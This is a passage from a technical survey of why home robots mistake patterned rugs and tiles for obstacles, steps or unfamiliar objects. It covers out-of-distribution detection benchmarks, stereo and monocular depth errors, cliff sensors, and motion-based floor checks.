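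Zhang and colleagues divide their test sets into a near group, which is harder to flag as unfamiliar, and a far group, which is easier. For ImageNet classifiers, the far group consists of Textures, plant photographs and a varied collection of web pictures. The table gives the AUROC for both groups with a ResNet-50. The last column gives results that Park and colleagues list for Textures alone, with a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10.

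| Familiarity score | Near group, ImageNet | Far group, ImageNet | Textures, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% | 89.9% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 77.4% | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% | 92.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 86.4% | 92.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% | 93.2% |

No score is best everywhere. The Mahalanobis distance is the worst of the six for the ImageNet network, but it is among the best on textures for the CIFAR-10 network.

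A detector with an AUROC near 90% can still accept many unfamiliar images as familiar. *DynProto* (2026) reports false-positive rates for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The system accepted 66% of the texture photographs as known objects when it used the highest softmax probability, and 52% when it used the energy score.

Newer classifiers do better. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ImageNet classifiers with 21 familiarity scores. With the best score for each classifier, the false-positive rate on Textures ranged from 34% for a ResNet-50 to 21% for EVA-02, a vision transformer. The researchers picked each best score after seeing the test results, so a designer who has to choose in advance would probably do worse. The best score for EVA-02 was a Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling every feature vector to the same length, so the scaling that damaged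 the energy score can help a distance method.

### Known objects in the test pictures

These rates include some correct answers. Bitterwolf and colleagues examined 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets and found that, excluding unclear cases, 25.6% of those from Textures contained an object on ImageNet's list. Many of the "striped" photographs, for example, show zebras, and the test counts the correct label "zebra" as a false positive. In a test set of places, 59.5% of the pictures contained known objects.

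Because 25.6% of the pictures in Textures contain known objects, a perfect system that accepts 95% of such pictures and flags all the others would still have a false-positive rate of about 24% (0.95 × 25.6%). Several of the classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested have rates of 21 to 22%, so the full test set can't show how well they handle real textures. On 288 texture photographs that contained no ImageNet objects, EVA-02's rate was 9.7%.

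The faulty pictures can also make a weaker network look better. In one photograph of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised the oranges in the background with high confidence, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was low enough for the system to flag the picture as unfamiliar, so the test counted this as a success.

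Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test set called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 pictures in 64 categories, and the researchers checked each picture themselves.

### Why close relatives are harder to flag

NINCO includes many things that closely resemble an ImageNet category. With the Mahalanobis distance, a vision transformer accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A doughnut has most of the features of a bagel, so a threshold low enough to accept nearly all bagels will accept most doughnuts too. A close-up of a cracked wall has little in common with any ImageNet category, so its logits are more likely to be low and its features far from every category. In the *DynProto* results, the energy score accepted 78% of NINCO's pictures, compared with 52% of the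 textures.

The network's list of categories is part of the problem. A similar vision transformer that had "fur seal" on its list correctly identified 92% of the same seals.

The claim that textures are easy is also partly circular, because Zhang and colleagues chose the far group for ImageNet by checking which test sets the methods handled well. On the full test sets, the best classifiers even do worse on Textures than on NINCO. EVA-02 accepted 21.2% of the pictures in Textures as familiar and 16.9% of those in NINCO, although the known objects in Textures explain much of this.

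Unfamiliar objects that are closely related to a known category remain very difficult to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 mislabeled ImageNet pictures that belonged to none of the 1,000 categories, such as a Denison barb (a fish) labeled "electric ray". Eight classifiers accepted 64 to 80% of these pictures as familiar, even with the best score for each classifier.

For a home robot, a rug medallion could be more like the doughnut than the cracked wall, because a dark oval may resemble a shoe more closely than most texture photographs resemble any ImageNet class. If the robot runs a detector before the classifier, the classifier also receives only the patches that the detector picked out as possible objects, so the false-positive rate is probably higher on those patches than on textures in general.

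### Giving a model words for "none of these"

Vision-language models such as CLIP measure the similarity between an image and each name on a list. A designer can add names of things that should not count as known objects, which researchers call negative labels. The familiarity score is then

score = K / (K + N)

where K is the sum of exp(similarity / 0.01) over the known names, and N is the same sum over the negative labels.

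Suppose a medallion has a similarity of 0.28 to "shoe" and 0.24 to "cable". If those are the only names, softmax gives "shoe" a probability of 98%. If the designer adds "patterned rug", with a similarity of 0.30, the familiarity score is only 12%, and the system can flag the medallion. Such a model can therefore answer "none of these" when its list includes a good description of what the picture shows. Chen and colleagues similarly found that CLIP handled concrete descriptions better than the phrase "none of the above".

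Choosing the negative labels is difficult. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on Textures. With only ImageNet's category names and the highest softmax probability as the score, the models accepted an average of 55% of the photographs as familiar. Adding thousands of general dictionary words as negative labels raised the rate to 66%, and adding lookalikes that a language model suggested for each category raised it to 72%. The rate fell to 7.5% when the negative labels were the test set's own category names, such as "striped" and "dotted".

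Designers can't normally know the right words in advance, but a home robot's designers know it will encounter rugs and tiles. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.7% on Textures with more carefully selected words, compared with 84.2% on NINCO.

However, the 7.5% may be too low. If about a quarter of the texture photographs contain known objects, the models must have flagged more than two thirds of those as unfamiliar too. A photograph of a zebra probably matched "striped" better than "zebra". Similarly, a robot with "striped rug" among its negative labels might withhold the label "sock" from a striped sock.

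### Searching for an object that is absent

A detector that takes a written prompt has to decide whether the named object is present. Ruis and colleagues showed that such detectors often report absent objects in single pictures. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested searches through eight whole apartments, using 100 to 1,000 stored images from each. The tests included 100 requests per apartment, 30% of them for objects that weren't there.

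One system stored captions of the images, retrieved the five that best matched the request, and asked a language model to choose one or answer that the object was absent. Another ran SAM 3, which separately estimates whether an object is present, on every image. A third used the captions to pick five images and ran SAM 3 only on those. The last gave the language model both the captions and SAM 3's scores.

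| System | Absent objects reported absent | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and language model | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| SAM 3 on every image | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| Captions, then SAM 3 | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Captions, then SAM 3 and language model | 77.5% | 78.3% |

The language model did badly alone because it could guess from the surroundings. A caption that mentions a sink and a bottle of cleaner makes dish soap seem likely, even if there isn't any. SAM 3 checked the picture itself, but running it on every image gave it many chances to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly reports an absent object in one image out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is about 39% in 500 images but only 0.5% in five. The measured error with five images was higher, at 7.5%, probably because the retrieved images were the ones most likely to mislead SAM 3.

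The third system reported objects less readily, so it also missed more real ones, especially when the request was a detailed description instead of a short name. In a further test on a real robot, with the camera about 1 m above the floor, this system wrongly reported one of 15 absent objects as present.

*DASH* (2025) found that most errors of OWLv2, a prompted detector, came from a few object categories, so an average error rate can hide a weakness with particular objects. Long prompts can cause another kind of error. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) observed that detectors often draw false boxes for individual words in a description. A robot looking for "a black cable on a patterned rug" might therefore draw a box around part of the rug.

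### Unusual sights on indoor robots

A robot can also check for anything unusual without having a list of objects to look for. Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards* with autoencoders, using more than 200,000 labelled frames from robots. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, then tries to reconstruct the image from them. After training on ordinary views, it should reconstruct similar views well and unusual ones badly. The average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels can therefore be used as an anomaly score.

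This work belongs to a series of datasets called Hazards and Robots. *Challenges in Visual Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (2022) describes three settings: a simulated drone in a tunnel, a real drone in a factory, and a real wheeled robot in university corridors with eight kinds of anomaly. The AUROC was 86% in the tunnel, 93% in the factory and 72% in the corridors. The corridors are the setting most like a home. Given a random ordinary view and a random anomaly from them, the detector would rate the ordinary view as more unusual 28% of the time.

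An autoencoder trained in rooms with plain floors would probably reconstruct a patterned rug badly and flag it as unfamiliar. A rug with very fine detail might get a high anomaly score even after a robot had crossed it many times, because fine detail is hard to compress.

### An unfamiliar rug can be harmless

Flagging a new rug would be correct in these tests, because the rug is unlike the training pictures. But the flag would not determine whether the robot should drive on. Mantegazza and colleagues propose that a robot could avoid anomalies where failure would have serious consequences, since an anomaly might indicate a hazard. In a home, however, many new things are harmless, and a familiar-looking cable is still dangerous.

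If a robot drives over anything it flags as unfamiliar, it will cross the new rug but also run into an unfamiliar toy. At the usual threshold, it will flag about 5% of the shoes and cables it could have recognised, and run into those too. If it avoids everything it flags, it will drive around the new rug, just as it drove around the phantom shoe.

A better familiarity score wouldn't resolve this. If the robot's camera records 200 views of a new rug and two of an unfamiliar toy, a perfect system will flag all 202, although only two show something the robot should avoid.

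A system could try to judge danger directly. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a robot that photographed a laboratory and a hallway every five seconds and used captions and a language model to classify anomalies and choose a response. A language model may well have learned that rugs are usually safe to cross, but if the caption described a woven line as a cable, the model would be working from the same error. The robot could check for a cable by measuring whether the line rises above the floor.

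## How a flat floor is measured as a step or an obstacle

Measuring height doesn't require identifying objects, but the measurement can also be wrong. A black rug can register as the top of a staircase, and a tiled floor as a raised ledge.

### Drop sensors and black rugs

A robot vacuum has cliff sensors, also called drop sensors, on its underside. A typical sensor has an infrared LED that shines light at the floor and a photodiode that detects the light that comes back. If too little light returns, the software treats the spot as a drop and turns the robot away.

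In 2021 Dmitry Krotov, an IBM researcher, shared a video of a Roomba driving around inside a rectangle on a rug without crossing its dark lines. The robot stayed inside because of its drop sensor, which shines an LED at the floor and does not use machine learning. Ben Kehoe, a research scientist at iRobot, explains in The Verge's *Need to trap a Roomba?* that black carpet reflects so little of the LED's light that the sensor gives the same reading as it would over a drop.

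This kind of sensor measures only brightness, and a surface can return little light because it is dark or far away. Suppose pale floorboards return 100 units of light, a black rug returns 4, and a shallow white step returns 5. Any threshold low enough to let the robot onto the rug would also let it drive off the step.

Kehoe said iRobot's newer models no longer had this problem, although it had taken years to find an affordable solution. Nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 Roombas on black rugs, so his claim is hard to check. Other manufacturers still warn about it. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* contradicts Kehoe by claiming that the problem affects every robot vacuum with infrared drop sensors, but the page is undated and may be old. Dreame's *How to Clean a Cliff Sensor on a Robot Vacuum* explains that cleaning the sensors won't help, because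 black dye absorbs infrared light.

The most recent evidence comes from two owners of the Tapo RV30 Max Plus on its manufacturer's forum. In *Tapo RV30 Max Plus not vacuuming carpet*, daanos (2026) wrote that a vacuum less than a month old reported obstructed cliff sensors on a black-and-white carpet. The same model had cleaned a cream carpet in another home without trouble. In February, daanos wrote that the company had no solution for high-contrast carpets. But in *Black rug*, hongu (2025) had reported that customer support sent new firmware that turns off the cliff sensors wherever the owner marks a rug on the map. The two owners listed different hardware versions, so the same firmware may not work for both.

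These complaints show that the problem persists in at least one current model, but not how common it is. In the first case, the dark pattern may not be the only cause, because the error continued after the owner taped over the sensors. However, the tape itself may have blocked the light. Turning the sensors off over a marked rug is reasonable in the middle of a room but could be dangerous at the top of a staircase, especially if the robot's map is slightly wrong.

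### Two cameras and a repeating pattern

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and measures distance from the difference between their images. Nearby points shift more from one image to the other than distant points do. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives the relationship from similar triangles:

Z = f × B / d

Z is the distance to a point, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses, and d the point's shift in pixels, called the disparity. If f is 500 pixels and B is 5 cm, a point on the floor 1 m away shifts by 25 pixels.

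To find the shift, the software has to identify the same point in both images. A common method takes a small block of pixels from the left image and searches along the same row of the right image for the best match. Suppose the floor has mosaic tiles that repeat every 10 pixels. The correct match is at a shift of 25 pixels, but the blocks at shifts of 15 and 35 pixels look almost the same. A shift of 15 pixels gives a distance of 1.67 m, and a shift of 35 pixels gives 0.71 m.

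If the camera is 10 cm above the floor and points straight ahead, the line of sight to the real point falls by 10 cm over 1 m. In the first error, the software places the point at 0.71 m, where the line has fallen by only 7.1 cm. This puts the point 2.9 cm above the floor and creates a phantom obstacle. In the second, the software places the point at 1.67 m, where the line has fallen by 16.7 cm. This puts the point 6.7 cm below the floor and creates a phantom hole.

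The tiles in this example are 2 cm wide, because 10 pixels at 1 m correspond to 10 × 1 m / 500. For tiles of width w, a match that is one tile off gives

wrong distance = Z × B / (B ± w)

The focal length cancels out, and the error is the same percentage at every distance. The mistake is less likely with larger tiles. For tiles 30 cm wide, the plus sign would put a point 1 m away at 14 cm, which requires a shift of 175 pixels, and the software may not search that far. The minus sign gives a negative distance, which is impossible. Small repeating patterns are therefore more likely to cause false depth readings, and *Stereo Depth with IR Pass Filter* (2025), a page from the stereo camera maker RealSense, lists small floor tiles among the patterns that cause them.

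*Mitigation of Repetitive Pattern Effect of Intel RealSense Depth Cameras D400 Series*, by Zhao, Nie and colleagues, describes the result as "ghost objects" that appear closer than the real surface. Fences and grids are the usual cause, but alternating lines on a flat surface can also produce them. The paper mentions only distances that are too short or missing, so phantom obstacles may be more common than phantom holes with these cameras. *Pushbroom Stereo for High-Speed Navigation in Cluttered Environments*, by Barry and Tedrake (2014), describes the same problem on a small aircraft, whose stereo system could register obstacles where there were only rows of windows. None of these sources measures how often such errors occur on household floors.

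The software can often detect that a match is ambiguous. Barry and Tedrake's program rejected any block that matched more than one place in the right image. *A Stereo Algorithm for Thin Obstacles and Reflective Objects* (2019) similarly discards a pixel's distance when the second-best match is nearly as good as the best. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, requiring a larger difference in quality between the two matches removed a false surface and left an area with no measured distance.

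That prevents the phantom obstacle, but the robot still has to decide whether to drive over an area with no measured distance, much as it has to decide what to do when an image is flagged as unfamiliar. Barry and Tedrake's filter also removed repeating patterns on real obstacles, which made some of those obstacles harder to detect. *The Role of Cyclopean-Eye in Stereo Vision* (2025) points out that matching alone can't determine the correct distance in such regions, so the software must also assume something about the shape of the surface.

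### Adding light to the floor

Another solution is to make the floor look less repetitive. Some stereo cameras have a projector that covers the scene with an irregular infrared pattern. Intel's *WhitePaper on Projectors for RealSense D4xx 1.0* (2019) recommends this mainly for blank surfaces, such as dimly lit white walls, which give the software nothing to match. The pattern also helps with tiles, because two identical tiles are lit differently.

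Bright sunlight can wash out the projected pattern. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this with a camping mat with repeating vertical lines. The camera measured false distances on the mat until they added a filter that let infrared light through and blocked some of the visible light. They also recommend a stronger projector. A patterned rug beside a sunny window could therefore cause errors that disappear in the evening. Separately, Intel reports that reflections from bright overhead lights have led warehouse robots with stereo cameras to detect objects that weren't there.

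A time-of-flight sensor avoids matching altogether. It sends out light and measures how long the light takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

Light from a time-of-flight sensor takes about 6.7 billionths of a second to return from a surface 1 m away. The colour of a tile doesn't change the travel time, so a printed pattern shouldn't look like a step as long as enough light comes back. A very dark rug might return too little light to measure, but unlike a simple drop sensor, a time-of-flight sensor can in principle tell a weak signal from a distant surface.

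Lidar and similar sensors also can't reliably measure transparent or mirror-like surfaces, according to *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024). Sunlight can interfere with sensors that supply their own light. Barry and Tedrake wrote in 2014 that the infrared depth sensors of the time, such as Microsoft's Kinect, didn't work outdoors in bright conditions.

### Distance estimated from a single image

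Many robots have only one forward-facing camera, and a single image doesn't determine distance. A dark oval could be part of a rug, the opening of a hole, or a larger object further away. Monocular depth estimation uses a network that has learned from many images how appearance usually relates to distance. If shapes with dark centres and shaded edges were nearly always recesses in its training images, the network could learn to use the shading as a shortcut feature for depth.

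*The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) tested such networks on surfaces painted to look three-dimensional. The test set, 3D-Mirage, has 468 photographs of street paintings, murals and advertisements. The researchers outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real people or objects in front of it. They took four random crops from each photograph, with the illusion filling at least 40% of each crop. A network then estimated the surface's depth from the full photograph and again from a crop. A reliable network should find a smooth surface both times.

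To score the results without knowing the true distances, the researchers measured how sharply the estimated surface bends. For three neighbouring pixels with depths a, b and c, the bend is

a − 2b + c

Depths of 10, 12 and 14 give a bend of 0, because the surface slopes steadily. Depths of 10, 12 and 9 give a bend of −5. The researchers rescaled the depths within each illusion to a common range and added up the largest 10% of the bends, ignoring their signs. They then combined the totals from the full photographs and the crops into one score. A high score means the network added bumps or edges to a smooth surface. Because of the rescaling, the score doesn't measure their height in centimetres.

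To find out what a plain surface would score, the researchers used an image-editing program to remove the painted illusions from four scenes. The original pictures scored about 861, and the edited ones scored 54. Adding noise to the edited pictures raised their score to 65 at most, so the painting probably caused most of the difference. But the comparison covers only four scenes and 16 crops, and the plain surfaces were computer-generated.

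On the main test, the 17 existing networks scored between 460 and 2,083. These scores are an imperfect way to rank the networks, because a network can score higher by making the same mistake in more detail. The large version of Depth Anything V2, a widely used network, scored 995, about twice its predecessor's score. Nguyen, Xu and Huang attribute the difference largely to its sharper output.

The crops consistently produced more bending than the full photographs. In one example, Depth Anything V2 estimated that a painted stretch of road was flat when given the whole street, but that it contained large obstacles when given only a crop. The surroundings seem to help a network detect that a painted surface is continuous with the ground around it.

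Training on indoor scenes also seemed to help. The medium-sized version of Depth Anything V2 scored 707 after indoor training and 1,439 after outdoor training, and the indoor-trained model's estimates changed less when the surroundings were missing. The researchers suggest that it learned to rely more on local detail because the rooms were cluttered and highly textured. This is mildly encouraging for home robots, although 707 is still far above the score for a plain surface.

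### Repairing a depth network

Nguyen, Xu and Huang then tried to correct the error in Depth Anything V2. They kept the network's original weights fixed and added about 4 million new ones, which they trained on 421 of the scenes. Inside each illusion, the training penalised bending and pulled the estimated depths towards simple surfaces fitted to the area just outside it. Elsewhere, it kept the estimates close to the original network's. The score fell from 995 to 59, nearly as low as the score for the plain surfaces.

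A low score alone isn't enough, because a network that flattened everything would also get one. When the researchers retrained the network's image encoder without the same protections, the score fell further, to 28. But that network was right only 59% of the time on a standard test of which of two points is closer, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The repaired network was right 96% of the time, so it had kept most of its general ability.

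Neither test shows whether the repaired network can still detect small obstacles on a patterned surface. The researchers haven't tested it on real potholes, kerbs or speed bumps, and they report that it still made errors on an unusually prominent painted cube. For a home robot, the most important test would be a cable on a patterned rug, because a network that has learned to treat painted lines as flat might treat the cable as flat too.

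### Whether stereo makes the same mistake

Bartolomei and colleagues built a smaller test called MonoTrap, with 26 indoor scenes that include apparent holes in walls and floors. They photographed each scene with a stereo camera and measured the true distances with lidar. Depth Anything V2 had an average error of 53.5% of the true distance, compared with 5.0% for RAFT-Stereo, a network that matches two images.

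The 53.5% error is partly due to how the network's output was converted into metres. Depth Anything V2 estimates relative depth, so the conversion used the scale and offset that best fitted the lidar measurements, and errors on the illusion distorted this fit. A fitting method that ignores outliers reduced the error to 27.9%, still more than five times the error for stereo.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree, concluding in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* that illusions mislead stereo systems as well. Their dataset covers almost 3,000 scenes, most of them from web videos or video generators. They used a stereo camera and lidar for the 72 scenes in the real part. Their results differ greatly between pictures on a flat surface and transparent objects, which they tested with a separate dataset, Booster. The table compares the two networks. Errors in pixels refer to the shift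 between the left and right images.

| Test | Depth Anything V2, one image | RAFT-Stereo, two images |
|---|---|---|
| MonoTrap's flat illusions | 53.5% | 5.0% |
| Yao's painted, printed and video scenes | 5.81 pixels | 1.62 pixels |
| Transparent objects in Booster | 7.19 pixels | 9.55 pixels |

The two teams therefore agree about flat pictures, where stereo is much more accurate. A painted hole is part of the floor's surface, so its edges shift between the two images exactly as much as any other marks on a flat floor would. The features visible in a mirror or through a window belong to other objects, so matching them correctly gives the distance to those objects instead of to the mirror or window. A stereo camera could therefore handle a painted hole well but mistake a lamp's reflection in polished tiles for something below the floor.

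Having two images doesn't guarantee this advantage. Yao and colleagues also tested Dust3R and VGGT, two networks that estimate a scene's geometry from several images. Their errors on the flat pictures were 6.74 and 6.16 pixels, slightly larger than Depth Anything V2's error with one image. Yao and colleagues think these networks rely too much on what scenes usually look like. Newer stereo systems also use features from monocular networks, partly to resolve ambiguous matches. Bartolomei's combined system had an error of 3.5% on MonoTrap, lower than RAFT-Stereo's, so these features don't necessarily make a stereo system vulnerable to painted holes.

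These results are consistent with the problem with mosaic tiles. A painted hole usually has distinctive edges that match in only one place, whereas a row of identical tiles has several plausible matches. Neither team reports separate results for small repeating tiles, so stereo's low error on painted holes is weak evidence of how well it works on a mosaic floor.

### A low camera with little else in view

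About 80% of the 3D-Mirage photographs show outdoor scenes, and most of the illusions are street art designed to look deep. Ordinary rugs have lines, borders and medallions, but few have the perspective and shading that make a street painting convincing. None of the three datasets measures errors on ordinary rugs seen from the height of a robot vacuum.

A low camera plausibly makes these errors more likely, but this is untested. The networks did worse when a crop removed the surroundings, and a robot's camera 10 cm above the floor may have little in view except a rug and the underside of a sofa, without the distant walls and floor edges that could help the network recognise a flat surface.

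The low angle also flattens the pattern in the image. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a round medallion 20 cm across and 1 m away appears about 100 pixels wide but only 10 pixels high. A dark medallion therefore looks like a narrow bar, which a network could mistake for the front edge of a step or the shadow under a low object. But the distortion could also spoil an illusion that works only from standing height, so a low camera might prevent some errors.

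To measure the overall effect, researchers could photograph the same patterned rugs from 10 cm and from standing height, with and without the surroundings, and compare the network's depth estimates with lidar measurements. They should put cables and shoes on some of the rugs to check that the network doesn't mistake real obstacles for flat floor. They should also record video, because a moving robot can compare successive frames instead of relying on one image.

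## Using the robot's own motion to separate patterns from objects

When a robot drives forward, a mark woven into a rug and the toe of a shoe shift by different amounts in its camera's image. A robot that knows how far it has moved can use this difference to check whether something stands above the floor, without identifying it. Some early robots relied on the floor's appearance instead, which worked only when the floor was plain.

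### Robots built for plain floors

Shakey was a mobile robot that the research institute SRI developed between 1966 and 1972. According to *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), the robot's designers avoided the problem of floor patterns by choosing tiles with no markings that the camera could detect. Light-coloured walls and evenly spaced overhead lights nearly eliminated shadows, and the obstacles were boxes and wedges with plain painted surfaces.

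Polly, a robot that gave tours of MIT's AI laboratory in the early 1990s, worked in an ordinary office building whose carpet had no visible texture. Horswill (1993) describes in *Polly* how the robot used this. Fifteen times a second, its program took an image of 64 by 48 pixels and marked the edges in it. In each column of pixels, the program moved up from the bottom until it reached an edge, and counted everything below it as free floor. On a flat floor, more distant objects appear higher in the image, so the height of the edge gave a rough distance. Polly slowed down as the nearest edge ahead came closer.

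Polly's designer deliberately chose the rule "a visible edge means an obstacle", which a modern recogniser might learn as a shortcut, and worked out when it would fail. *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment*, Horswill's later analysis of the same robot, states that a texture detector can replace a floor detector only if the floor has no texture and the obstacles do. On a textured carpet, the robot could still use height in the image to measure distance, but it would need another way to tell floor from object.

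Polly's errors followed from this condition. Its most common failure was braking for strong shadows. It also braked for reflections of the overhead lights on the building's very shiny ninth floor. Where carpets of different colours met, it could mistake the boundary for an obstacle. Horswill made the program recognise such a boundary when the robot approached it head-on, and then ignore horizontal lines. This could also have made the robot miss a cable lying straight across the corridor. Polly made the opposite mistake in some parts of a building at Brown University, where the boundary between floor and wall was too faint for it to detect.

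A robot can also recognise the floor by its colour. The system in *Appearance-Based Obstacle Detection with Monocular Color Vision* (Ulrich and Nourbakhsh, 2000) labels each pixel as ground or obstacle by its colour. It learns the ground's colours while someone drives the robot around, and in one mode it continues to learn as the robot works. Such a robot could learn the colours of a patterned rug, but if it treats the rug as an obstacle the first time, it may never drive over it and learn that it is part of the floor. The robot would also tend to miss a brown shoe on a brown floor.

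*Obstacle Detection Using Adaptive Color Segmentation and Color Stereo Homography* (Batavia, 2001) combined colour with geometry, using a stereo camera on an outdoor robot. The method suited fairly flat ground of roughly one colour. Geometry can also help a robot with a single camera if the robot moves.

### How a mark on the floor should move

Suppose a robot's camera is level and 10 cm above the floor, with a focal length of 500 pixels. A dark point appears in the image 50 pixels below the horizon. If the point is a printed mark on the floor, it is 500 × 10 / 50, or 100 cm, away. After the robot advances 20 cm, the mark is 80 cm away and should appear 500 × 10 / 80, or 62.5 pixels, below the horizon.

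If the point is really the top of an object 4 cm high, it is only 6 cm below the camera. To appear in the same place, it must have been 60 cm away. It is now 40 cm away, so it moves to 500 × 6 / 40 = 75 pixels below the horizon. A point below the floor is further away than it seems, so it moves less than the printed mark.

| What the point is | Distance before | Position before | Position after |
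|---|---|---|---|
| Printed mark on the floor | 100 cm | 50 px | 62.5 px |
| Top of a 4 cm object | 60 cm | 50 px | 75 px |
| Top of a 5 mm cable | 95 cm | 50 px | 63.3 px |
| Point 5 cm below the floor | 150 cm | 50 px | 57.7 px |

For a robot that also turns, or whose camera is tilted, the prediction takes a more general form:

H = K(ΔR − ΔC nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

H is a homography, a 3-by-3 table of numbers that converts the position of any floor point in the new image into its position in the earlier one. K is a table containing the camera's focal length and the centre of its image, and K⁻¹ reverses its effect. ΔR is the camera's rotation between the two images, and ΔC is its change in position, expressed in the camera's own coordinates. The vector n is the direction at right angles to the floor, and d is the camera's height above the floor. The small T means n is written as a row, so that ΔC nᵀ is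 also a 3-by-3 table.

The formula works from right to left. K⁻¹ turns a pixel into a line of sight, the bracket works out where that line's floor point was relative to the earlier camera position, and K turns the result back into a pixel. When the camera is level and the robot drives straight ahead by a distance s, the formula reduces to

earlier position = y / (1 + s × y / (f × d))

where y is the point's new position in pixels below the horizon and f is the focal length. With a y of 62.5, this gives 62.5 / 1.25, or 50, as in the table.

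The robot's software then tracks the point from one image to the other and compares its actual movement with the prediction. A phantom shoe fails this test because the top of a real shoe would move much further than a rug medallion. For a 4 cm object, the difference is 12.5 pixels, which is easy to measure.

A falsely detected cable is much harder to rule out. The top of a 5 mm cable moves to 63.3 pixels, less than one pixel from a printed line. The geometric check is therefore weakest for the object that looks most like part of a rug's pattern.

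For an object that is low compared with the camera, the difference is roughly

f × h × s / (Z − s)²

where h is the object's height and Z is its distance at the start. A camera with twice the focal length in pixels would double the difference. Getting closer helps more. If the robot starts 50 cm from the cable instead of 1 m, the cable and the printed line end up about 6 pixels apart. But by then the cable is less than 30 cm ahead, which leaves the robot little room to react.

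The direction of the line also matters. When a robot drives straight along a stripe, every point on the stripe moves along its length in the image, so the stripe still looks the same. The same is true of a straight cable pointing away from the robot. Unless the line has visible marks or an end, the software can't measure how far its points have moved.

Small tiles can cause matching errors here, as they do in stereo cameras. On a floor with 2 cm tiles, two neighbouring joints 1 m ahead are about one pixel apart in the first image. If the software matches one joint to the next nearer one, the flat floor seems to rise by 9 mm, which is more than the height of the cable.

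### A test on reflective floors

Feng Xue and colleagues tested a version of this check in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera*. They focused mainly on reflections, which often have more visible detail than the floor itself. A reflected object appears as far below the floor as the real object is above it. With the camera in the earlier example, the reflection of a door handle 30 cm high would move from 50 pixels to only 52.6, while a printed mark would move to 62.5.

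Earlier systems often worked out the floor's position from points they tracked in the images. On a shiny floor, many of those points belong to reflections, so these systems can find a plane that doesn't exist. Xue and colleagues instead measured the camera's height and calibrated the floor's direction once, by hand-marking at least four matching floor points in two images. After that, the robot's wheel sensors supplied its motion, so reflections couldn't affect the prediction.

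The system first looks for edges where one object seems to end in front of another, and draws candidate boxes around groups of them. For each box, it measures how far the edge points are from their predicted positions, and in which direction. A random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, uses these two measurements and 17 others describing the box's appearance, size and position to estimate how well the box fits a real obstacle. When fast motion makes the tracking unreliable, the system switches to a second forest that ignores the motion measurements. The system then uses votes from the 50 highest-scoring boxes to decide which pixels belong to obstacles.

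The researchers recorded 223 videos in 15 indoor scenes. They used 117 of the videos, with 1,711 labelled images, for training and the other 106, with 1,709 images, for testing. No scene appeared in both sets. They compared their system with an earlier method of their own and with four segmentation networks, which label every pixel of a single image. In the table, a marked region counts as a false alarm if more than half of it lies on the floor.

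| Method | Obstacles found | False alarms per frame | Floor pixels marked as obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 54.3% | 1.15 | 0.78% |
| ENet | 51.4% | 55.22 | 0.96% |
| BiSeNet | 64.9% | 5.37 | 4.33% |
| DeepLab v3+ | 52.0% | 2.48 | 0.28% |
| Earlier method | 61.7% | 3.46 | 2.01% |
| New method | 77.5% | 1.87 | 1.98% |

The new method found the most obstacles, but FCN raised fewer false alarms. ENet's 55 false alarms per frame covered less than 1% of the floor, so most of them must have been tiny. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers set the last two methods to mark about 2% of floor pixels wrongly, and the networks had no such setting.

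Without its two motion measurements, the system found 64.5% of the obstacles and raised 1.86 false alarms per frame, compared with 77.5% and 1.87 for the full system. At this setting, the motion check helped the robot find real obstacles but didn't reduce false alarms. Much of the drop in false alarms from the earlier method seems to come from other changes, including a new way of combining overlapping boxes. With the old way, the full system raised 2.46 false alarms per frame.

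A designer could probably use the extra accuracy to reduce false alarms instead, by requiring stronger evidence before the system reports an obstacle. The researchers compared their two methods with each set to mark 60% of the obstacle pixels. The earlier method wrongly marked 3.69% of floor pixels, and the new one wrongly marked 0.85%. But the new method also uses the new way of combining boxes, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the motion check.

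These results are indirect evidence about patterned rugs. The scenes include patterned floors, but the results don't separate errors caused by patterns from errors caused by reflections, and the camera was much higher than a robot vacuum's. One example, though, shows a round stool on a floor with several textures and only faint reflections. The textures caused errors in all four networks, while the new method marked the stool correctly.

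The four networks date from 2018 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how well a current network would do. Flat illusions can still mislead newer networks that estimate a scene's geometry from several images, as Yao and colleagues found with Dust3R and VGGT. The homography doesn't rely on what scenes usually look like, so it can be wrong only if the measured motion, the tracking, or the assumption of a flat floor is wrong.

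### What makes the prediction wrong

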